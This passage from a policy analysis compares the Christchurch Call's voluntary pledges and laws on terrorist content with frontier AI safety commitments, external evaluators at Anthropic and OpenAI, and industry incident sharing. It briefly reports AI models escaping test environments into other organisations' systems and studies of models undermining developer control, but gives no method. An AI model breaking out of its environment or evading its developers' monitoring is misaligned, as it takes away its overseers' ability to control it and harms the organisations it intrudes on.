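Howell also pointed to a man who livestreamed his self-immolation outside the Israeli embassy in Washington in February 2024, and said the video remained easy to find. This case is hard to judge under a pledge on terrorist and violent extremist content, because the man harmed only himself, in protest, and many people would defend the public's right to see the footage. Whether the pledge covers the video again depends on a definition that the Call lacks.

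Howell and the Herald disagree mostly because they discuss different measures. The Herald discusses joint emergency procedures, which no company could have set up alone, while Howell discusses detection tools, which a large company can build whenever it chooses. The Call's influence is more plausible for the emergency procedures.

### The laws on terrorist content

Governments passed laws without waiting to see whether the pledge worked. Australia rushed through its law on "abhorrent violent material" in April 2019, before the Call existed, according to Computerworld's *Facebook, Google back 'Christchurch Call' in wake of terror attack*. Other governments followed over the next six years.

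| Law | Applies from | What it requires | Largest fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, abhorrent violent material act | April 2019 | Remove such material "expeditiously" and report it to the police | A$10.5 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is greater |
| Australia, Online Safety Act 2021 | January 2022 | Remove the most serious material within 24 hours of a notice; answer the regulator's questions | Civil penalties that vary with the breach |
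| New Zealand, 2021 amendment to its censorship law | February 2022 | Comply with official takedown notices | NZ$200,000 |
| European Union, terrorist content regulation | June 2022 | Remove content within one hour of an official order | 4% of worldwide turnover |
| European Union, Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for others | Explain removals and handle complaints; the largest must also assess risks and undergo audits | 6% of worldwide turnover |
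| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act 2023 | March 2025 for illegal content | Assess the risk of illegal content and remove it swiftly once aware of it | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The EU's one-hour rule is the strictest deadline. An authority in any member state can send an order to a company that hosts users' content, wherever the company is based, and the hour starts when the company receives it. The 4 percent fine is for systematic or persistent failure to comply. If the authorities find that a service is exposed to terrorist content, the company must also act against that content. It can choose which measures to take and does not have to use automated filters. The regulation defines terrorist content by referring to offences in EU law and excludes material published for journalism, research, education or art. The Call contains no such definition or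 exclusion.

Facebook would have met the one-hour deadline in Christchurch, because it took down the original video within minutes of hearing from the police. The damage came from the 1.5 million copies that people tried to upload over the next day, and no authority could have written an order for each. Such a deadline works best on a platform that ignores requests. To deal with many altered copies, companies need hashes and a way to warn one another, which GIFCT provides.

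The Digital Services Act comes closer to the Call's commitments on reporting and algorithms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services, including their recommendation systems, contribute to the spread of illegal content. They must then reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit. Approved researchers can request data, whereas under the Call outsiders spent years negotiating for access to data from two companies. Regulators can compel platforms to comply with the Act, although each platform still writes the first assessment and pays its own auditor.

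These laws also make it harder to tell why companies published transparency reports. The number of leading services that publish reports on terrorist content more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, then grew more slowly. The EU regulation, which requires annual reports from companies that act against terrorist content, took effect in mid-2022. The first increase is therefore better evidence that voluntary pressure worked than the later ones are, but companies could already expect the law in 2021.

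### Where the laws also fall short

A law can impose fines and deadlines on companies that would never sign a pledge, but these may not change what the companies do. In October 2025 the British regulator, Ofcom, fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan has no offices in Britain and had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

A company that supports the Call can also resist a government's order to remove content. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, and Australia's regulator ordered Meta and X to remove the footage. Meta complied, but X only hid it from users in Australia, arguing that one country should not decide what the rest of the world could see. In May the Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order for worldwide removal, and the regulator dropped the case in June. X's argument was serious,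 and many defenders of free speech shared it. The Call's commitment to remove terrorist content permanently did not settle the dispute, because removal must also be consistent with human rights and no one has authority under the Call to rule when the two conflict.

New Zealand's law has a different limitation, which is that its fines would be serious for a small forum but negligible for Meta. The NZ Herald pointed out that, if the law had been in force in March 2019, officials could have served Facebook with a takedown notice and sought a fine of up to $200,000.

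### Do pledges delay laws or prepare them?

The timing of new laws gives little support to the idea that companies signed the Christchurch Call to put off regulation, a motive critics often suspect behind voluntary pledges. The European Commission proposed its terrorist content law in September 2018, before the Call, and the EU adopted it in April 2021. Two and a half years is not unusually slow for a disputed EU law, and the disputes were mostly about filters, cross-border orders and free expression. Australia legislated both before and after the Call's summit.

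Companies that signed the Call had little basis for claiming later that governments had promised not to pass laws. The text that the French Foreign Ministry published lists "regulatory or policy measures" among the steps governments might take, provided they respect human rights and a free, open internet.

If the Call delayed legislation anywhere, New Zealand is the most likely place, because Ardern chose a voluntary agreement and her officials doubted that they could enforce anything tougher. But the country passed its takedown law within three years of the attack. It later abandoned a broader plan to regulate online platforms, in May 2024, the same month Luxon announced the end of public funding for the Call. A government using the Call as a substitute for law would have had reason to keep funding it.

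The United States is harder to classify. Section 230 of its Communications Decency Act still shielded platforms from most liability for what users post, and the NZ Herald reported in 2021 that Ardern had declined to press for reform. But American lawmakers had been arguing about Section 230 for reasons unrelated to the Call, and the US government had stayed out of the Call for its first two years, so the Call probably did not hold them back.

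The claim that pledges prepare the way for laws is better supported, but it can be overstated. Four months after the summit, InternetNZ's *Checking in on the Christchurch Call* described the Call as a catalyst and noted that countries had begun to take regulatory action. The two most important laws of that period were already under way, so the Call cannot have started them. The Digital Services Act covers several of the same subjects as the Call's company commitments, including appeals, public reporting and algorithms. But these were common demands in European debates about platforms by 2019, so the overlap does not show that lawmakers took them from the Call.

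The Call's more practical contribution was to give regulators crisis protocols they could work with. When Ofcom reviewed the Buffalo attack, it assessed how well the existing protocols had performed and found them useful. The Digital Services Act also provides for voluntary crisis protocols, under which platforms and authorities prepare for emergencies together. Lawmakers evidently thought legal orders were poorly suited to the first hour after an attack, when nobody yet knows which files to remove or where they are.

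Legislation also influenced the voluntary measures. The threat of it helped to produce the hash database in 2016, and the prospect of a European law may explain some of what companies did after the Paris summit. Brainbox noted in 2021 that the main trend was already from self-regulation to legislation, but thought voluntary measures would still have value alongside laws. The weakness of voluntary measures is that companies can withdraw from them. When X left GIFCT in 2025, it gave up the shared hashes and the alerts but remained subject to the EU's one-hour removal orders.

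## What frontier AI companies have pledged, and how they have kept it

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began making safety pledges to governments in July 2023. Some of them also support the Christchurch Call, but their safety pledges deal with different dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons or that act against their developers' intentions.

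### The White House and Bletchley promises of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour, to label AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their models can do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

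The White House did not set up any way to monitor these promises, so Wang, Huang and two colleagues did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

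These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Some of the 16 companies build few models of their own, so they had little to protect. A zero means that an outsider could find no evidence, and most zeros do not prove a breach. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

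A promise made in November 2023 was easier to check. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute knew whether it had received a model, but the public learned that access was missing only through press reporting.

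### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the most detailed of these pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the companies had to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Neither the Christchurch Call nor the Paris Call had such a deadline.

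The table records whether an outsider could show a breach of each promise from public information, the same test used for the Christchurch Call. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises, and the table uses that wording.

| What companies promised | What would count as evidence of a breach | Could an outsider show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks throughout its lifecycle, including before deployment | The company released a model without assessing it | Rarely |
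| Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" | The framework contains no thresholds | Yes |
| Set out "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold | The framework describes no such processes | Yes |
| Not develop or deploy a model "at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Internal tests show a model above a threshold, and the company carried on | No |
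| Publish a safety framework before the French summit | The company had published nothing by February 2025 | Yes |

Three of the five pass, which is a better result than either the Christchurch Call or the Paris Call achieves, but all three concern what a company writes down.

The promise to stop is the most demanding in any of these pledges, since keeping it could require a company to give up its most valuable product. It is also the hardest to check, because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that set very high thresholds might never have to stop, and outsiders would not see the test results that could show it should have stopped.

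The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The Christchurch Call has a similar exception for algorithms.

### How many companies published a framework

Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The other eight had not, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Companies faced no fine for failing to publish, but anyone could see which ones had not done so.

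The pledge can be credited with only some of the 12 frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one before the Seoul summit. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, which suggests that the February deadline hurried some companies. But the European Union's AI Act had become law in August 2024, which gave any company planning to sell a frontier model in Europe another reason to write down its risk policy.

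The frameworks are also weaker than their number suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 on 65 criteria, some adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company could therefore keep the Seoul promise to publish a framework without committing to anything that others could hold it to.

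### Promises that companies disputed or changed

In March 2025 Google publicly released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a report on its safety tests, and published a short one some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The companies had promised in Seoul to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but the text has no timetable for publishing test results, so both sides could defend their reading. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

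Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it openly dropped the commitment to pause alone, arguing that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, and it applies to every company that made the Seoul promise. But a promise to stop matters most when competitors are not stopping, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue.

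Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There are good reasons to revise a threshold as the science improves, but revisions make things difficult for outsiders because a company's policy may have changed by the time one of its models gets close to a threshold.

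An evaluator with private access can assess a company better than one without it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's evidence on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

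### Reports to the G7 and the later summits

In October 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers as part of its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. It works like the OECD's framework for terrorist content, except that companies report how they manage the risks of AI. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Readers can see who answered and compare what they wrote, but the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

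Governments asked less of companies at the summits after Seoul. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to join, and the declaration set no tests or thresholds for companies. In Delhi a year later, AI companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. Both promises may be useful, but neither is about catastrophic risk. France returned to that subject in November 2026 with its new Paris Call on AI, which is too recent to have a record.

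### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made both the 2023 and the Seoul promises, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should:

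- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

The clause on hacking followed several incidents in which companies' models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

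Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It also had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for their technical controls, and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards in place. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

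These deadlines make part of the accord easy to check, provided each company names its auditor. But the companies did not agree on when the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company's contract with its auditor now matters more than the text of the pledge, because the accord leaves the contract to set what the auditor can access and whether it may publish.

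### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators had already seen more of these companies than the Christchurch Call's civil society network ever saw of the Call's supporters. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for evaluators based inside the company. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work, and linked the arrangement to both the White House accord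 and Amodei's promise.

The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

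A company's right to redact can remove much of the evidence from a published review. In November METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern about a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. METR could reveal that the redactions had happened and list the kinds of evidence affected, so readers know what is missing, but they still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

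Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they should not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take back any powers METR has.

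The last point is the strongest. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever the contract allows, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The Christchurch Call's advisory network faced similar pressure and voted not to publish its reports on individual supporters. METR has so far behaved differently, most clearly in its October review.

### METR's October review

In its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

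Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not sure that its methods would reveal a higher risk. A safety case that relies on models' limited abilities gets weaker as new models become more capable.

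The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public evidence.

METR did this review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing criticism it could have blocked. However, the review was fairly light, since METR relied on the report alone and did not yet have employee-like access.

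Anthropic kept its promise to publish a risk report, but independent experts found the report inadequate for its purpose. Checking only whether companies kept their promises would not have revealed this.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's pledge on 12 September by promising evaluators "employee level" access too. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a limited task:

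- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
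- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's role is closer to contract work than to an audit, as Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The other three are investigating questions whose answers could embarrass OpenAI.

Apollo's terms are the most fully documented. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns only from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its own work as essential to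 the deal. OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication.

The rule about conversations matters because employees are often the first to know that something is wrong. An assessor who hears of a problem in conversation has to find documents that show it or wait for the company to confirm it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the work and thinks highly of the assessors. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have met it while falling short of Altman's pledge.

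### Which promises are now law

Since 2025, lawmakers have made several of these promises legally binding. The White House accord says this may make sense "over time", but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. The binding rules therefore come from the European Union and American states.

| Law | Applies from | What it requires of frontier developers | Largest fine |
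|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
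| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

Under the EU law, companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale in August 2025 into line.

California's law now requires large developers to publish a framework, which was the easiest Seoul promise to check, and to follow it. But each company still writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found is therefore also a legal problem, because a prosecutor will struggle to show that a company broke such a vague rule.

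None of the three laws includes the promise to stop as companies made it in Seoul. EU law comes closest because it lets the European Commission order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission would base such an order on its own view of the risk, not on a threshold the company chose.

These laws also do not require a company to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are still voluntary, though the public has learned more about the companies' safety from these arrangements than from any framework.

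## Which parts of the two calls could work for frontier AI

In June 2023, five months after leaving office, Jacinda Ardern proposed the Christchurch Call as a model for governing AI. She did not claim to be an expert on AI, but wrote in *There's a model for governing AI. Here it is* that "the model itself" was perhaps the most useful thing the Call could add to the debate. She argued that the technology changes too quickly for "any single regulatory fix", that solutions have to work across borders, and that "government alone can't do the job", so the companies that develop AI had to share the work. Parts of her argument appear in NZEdge's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI*.

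As evidence, she said that the Call had more than 120 members, that GIFCT had gained dedicated funding and staff, and that new crisis protocols had enabled companies to stop the Buffalo livestream within two minutes. The timing does not support the last claim, because Twitch cut off the stream long before GIFCT activated its protocol. GIFCT's reform is better evidence, because it shows that rival companies will build something together when governments press them.

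A more serious objection is that frontier AI poses a different problem from terrorist content. The Christchurch video came from someone outside the companies, no large platform wanted it, and the platforms gave up little by deleting it. The risks of frontier AI come from the companies' own products, and the safe choice may be to delay or abandon one. The Christchurch Call came closest to this kind of conflict in its work on recommendation algorithms, where outsiders waited four years for a small study of two platforms.

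Ardern's point about speed also applies to pledges. The Call's commitments stayed the same even after two chatbot companies joined.

### Cyber policy as a blueprint

The Paris Peace Forum, the Paris Call's secretariat, made a proposal for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) argues that cyber policy is a better guide to AI than aviation, chemical or nuclear regulation, because AI and cyber both change very fast and rest on similar technology. It credits two decades of cyber diplomacy with building trust between states, confirming that international law applies online, bringing companies and civil society into the discussion, and setting up practical cooperation between emergency response teams.

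They recommend adapting existing rules where possible, and suggest five steps for each new risk:

1. Check whether the risk falls within the scope of an existing cybersecurity framework.
2. Assess whether the measures in that framework reduce the risk enough.
3. Identify the gaps, and ask whether changes to the framework could fill them.
4. Compare the cost of adapting the framework with the cost of creating a new one.
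5. Choose one, and plan how to carry it out.

The method works well when a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, since laws against fraud and hacking already apply. It is less useful when a model breaks into a computer without anyone asking it to. Rice and Lindsey Curtet deliberately consider only people who use AI to do harm and leave out malfunctions, so their blueprint does not cover a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

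They also acknowledge failures in cyber policy. Negotiations took years and often ended in voluntary norms that nobody enforced, standards multiplied without a common vocabulary, and states rarely said publicly who was behind an attack. A sceptic could see these failures as a reason to follow a different example.

The report draws on a fairly narrow survey of 50 people in the Paris Call community, mostly from Europe and North America. Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure helped to pay for the report and contributed to it. All three sell cybersecurity products, so they would benefit from its conclusion that governments should invest in AI-powered cyber defence, though that does not make the conclusion wrong.

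One of the report's premises has also become outdated. In early 2025 its experts thought AI would make attacks faster and more frequent without changing their basic nature, so existing frameworks could cope for a while. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), published 17 months later, describes misuse on an "industrial" scale. In the fastest intrusions, attackers took a median of 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data, about four times as fast as a year earlier. In one test, a model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help in three of ten attempts, though with no one defending the network. The experts were right that attacks would get faster, but that change alone may be too much for institutions that take years to negotiate.

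### What could take the place of a hash

GIFCT's database works because it deals with existing, fixed videos, and companies can share a video's hash without spreading the video itself. Frontier AI has no exact equivalent, but developers could usefully warn one another about several things.

| What a developer could share | What another developer could do with it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Details of an account or group that misuses its model | Look for the same people among its own users | Attackers open new accounts, and some suspicions are wrong |
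| A way of getting around a model's safeguards | Test its own model and repair the weakness | The warning can teach others the method |
| A finding that a model has a dangerous ability | Test its own models for the same ability | The finding may reveal commercial progress |
| An account of an accident or near miss | Check for the same fault | The account may embarrass the company or lead to legal claims |

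Account details are the most like a hash, because they identify something known. But resellers now pool many fraudulent accounts and sell access to mainstream models, as the Paris Peace Forum explains, so one attacker can hide behind many names. A warning about safeguards is the least like a hash, because a company usually can't explain a "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules) without describing it well enough for someone else to use it.

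AI companies already share some information about frontier AI risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members signed a voluntary agreement to do so in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in a pilot. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives a warning may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or tests. This reduces the commercial risk of sharing, because a rival may not use the information to build a better product.

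None of the three categories explicitly covers a company's own accidents and near misses, although the Frontier Model Forum thinks minor incidents are better suited to voluntary sharing than to compulsory reporting. The Forum says the first year produced "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples or figures. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the exchange works. GIFCT at least publishes the size of its database and the labels on its entries.

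Even if AI developers shared everything they knew with each other, they would still lack much of the evidence. Developers see what people ask their models to do but seldom learn whether an attack succeeded. Companies that monitor networks or protect devices see the attack but usually cannot tell whether the attacker used AI. The Paris Peace Forum points out that there is no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related, so these records are hard to combine. GIFCT's taxonomy may therefore be more useful to AI companies than its hashes, because comparing incidents requires common labels.

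The Paris Peace Forum has started a network of AI developers, security companies, researchers and public agencies to work on this. Members contribute information they already publish or choose to share, and the network planned to issue its first annual index of AI misuse in November 2026. A yearly summary can help diplomats and regulators set priorities, but it cannot warn anyone about an attack in progress, and the network does not try to provide such warnings.

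Douek's worry about errors that spread through shared databases also applies to AI. If one developer mistakes a security researcher for an attacker and passes the details to other developers, the researcher could lose access to every leading model at once. An appeal to one company would not be enough unless it also corrected the shared record.

### Who would declare an AI emergency

A livestreamed attack is public within minutes, but an AI emergency may be visible only to the company responsible. For example, thieves might copy a model's weights, or tests might show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. In 2026 several companies' models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The right response depends on the event. The police and intelligence agencies need to know about stolen weights. If a model has entered someone else's computer, the owner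 needs to know before almost anyone else.

The Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and aims to prevent harm. Incident reporting means telling an authority about an incident after it has happened, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident while it is under way and repairing the damage. The new laws in California and New York deal with reporting. Their deadlines of three days or more may suit a regulator but are far too slow for an organisation with an intruder in its network. Requiring reports also does not give the authority that receives them the staff or skill to act.

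The Frontier Model Forum says the affected developer usually leads the response, with outside help. This makes sense for technical repairs, since the developer knows the system best, but less sense for deciding when to alert others. GIFCT's members had little reason to delay after the Buffalo attack, because the attacker had no connection to them. A developer whose own model caused the problem may want to wait until it has a fuller or more flattering explanation.

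GIFCT's rule that a board of companies declares the emergency is therefore a poor one to copy. An AI protocol could require the developer to notify any victims and a named public body within hours, and let that body declare an emergency whether or not the developer agrees. Governments would still have to decide which body acts when the developer, the data centre and the victim are in three countries.

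The simpler parts of the Christchurch protocol transfer easily to frontier AI. Officials and companies agreed in advance whom to contact, then met in Wellington to rehearse their response to an attack. AI companies and governments could do the same within months, without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

They would find it much harder to agree on what everyone does next. Other developers could check their models for the same fault or block the same attacker. The most drastic form of cooperation on Felstead's list is an agreement that companies will pause development if a model passes certain safety thresholds. That would mean giving up more than companies do under the Christchurch protocol.

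### A small club and the developers outside it

Very few companies can build a frontier model, so a group of them could be small enough for its members to know and watch one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds that voluntary rules are more likely when a field is small, its risks are prominent, and the government looks ready to step in. All three conditions held for the large platforms in 2019 and hold for frontier AI now, but they don't make the rules more likely to be strict. The study also finds that governments usually step in afterwards to develop the rules and turn them into law.

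The current group of companies is incomplete. xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026, but the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot included neither of them, nor any Chinese developer.

Developers of open-weight models are a harder problem. They publish the model's weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The developer then can see very little of how people use the model and cannot take it back. The Paris Peace Forum reports that attackers are moving towards these models. Extremists made a similar move after 2019, to sites that did not moderate content.

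The comparison makes the AI problem look easier than it is. Extremists who moved to fringe sites lost most of their audience, but a single group could do serious damage with a downloaded model without any audience. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI … before it’s too late* argues that rules for AI must be comprehensive because one bad actor or "breakaway algorithm" could threaten everyone.

That argument is stronger for some kinds of cooperation than for others. If six companies warn one another about weaknesses, they are safer whatever anyone else does. If the same six stopped training while others continued, they might achieve nothing except losing their lead.

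GIFCT and Tech Against Terrorism also helped companies that had not joined a scheme, through free software, coaching and alerts. The Frontier Model Forum plans to distribute safety tools more widely. Developers of open-weight models need such help before release, because they can do little about an alert that arrives afterwards.

### Should companies help to make the rules?

Companies know things about their models that governments don't. CyberScoop reports that the companies hold much of the expertise on what frontier models can do, and that some people worry about American agencies relying on them too heavily. *The AI Power Paradox* gives one reason officials struggle to keep up: the computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* describes technology companies as "effectively exerting sovereignty"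 over the rules in their own domains.

Whether companies need to take part wherever governments make rules for AI depends on what they would be there to do.

Companies need to help work out how to carry out the rules, because only they can change their models. GIFCT is an example of what they can do in that role.

Companies are also useful as advisers. In the Christchurch negotiations they told the drafters what was technically feasible, and a rule written without such advice may be impossible to follow. However, Rice and Lindsey Curtet acknowledge concerns that companies have conflicts of interest, argue for self-regulation and increase the influence of rich countries. Publishing the advice would help, because outsiders could see which changes a company had asked for. They cannot see this for the Christchurch Call because New Zealand withheld parts of its drafting records.

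The third kind of seat would give companies a vote on how much risk is acceptable and when a release must stop. Companies' knowledge does not justify giving them that vote. A bank understands its loans better than its supervisor does, which justifies the supervisor demanding the records but doesn't justify letting the bank set its own limits. Governments also know things that companies don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists things the US government has that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. It also says that key choices about AI should go through democratic processes.

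The people who would suffer from a mistake have a better claim than the companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that releases a risky model profits if all goes well, but the public suffers most of the harm if it does not. Knowing how to build models also gives companies no special insight into how much danger other people should accept. This argument applies to people outside the countries where the companies are based, too. Rice and Lindsey Curtet cite a UN advisory body's review of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none.

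In practice, billions of people cannot negotiate a safety rule. Their governments may lack experts, disagree for years or represent them badly. Companies may refuse to cooperate or threaten to leave a small market, as New Zealand's officials feared.

This reply is right about who can attend, but it doesn't show that companies should make the final decisions. Legislatures regularly decide on behalf of people who cannot attend, after hearing evidence from industry. Governments of large markets also have the leverage that New Zealand lacked, and the European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a model. It would be better for public authorities to set the limits and for companies to advise and carry out the rules. At GIFCT, companies decide and governments advise, so AI companies should not copy its board.

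### The antitrust lawsuit

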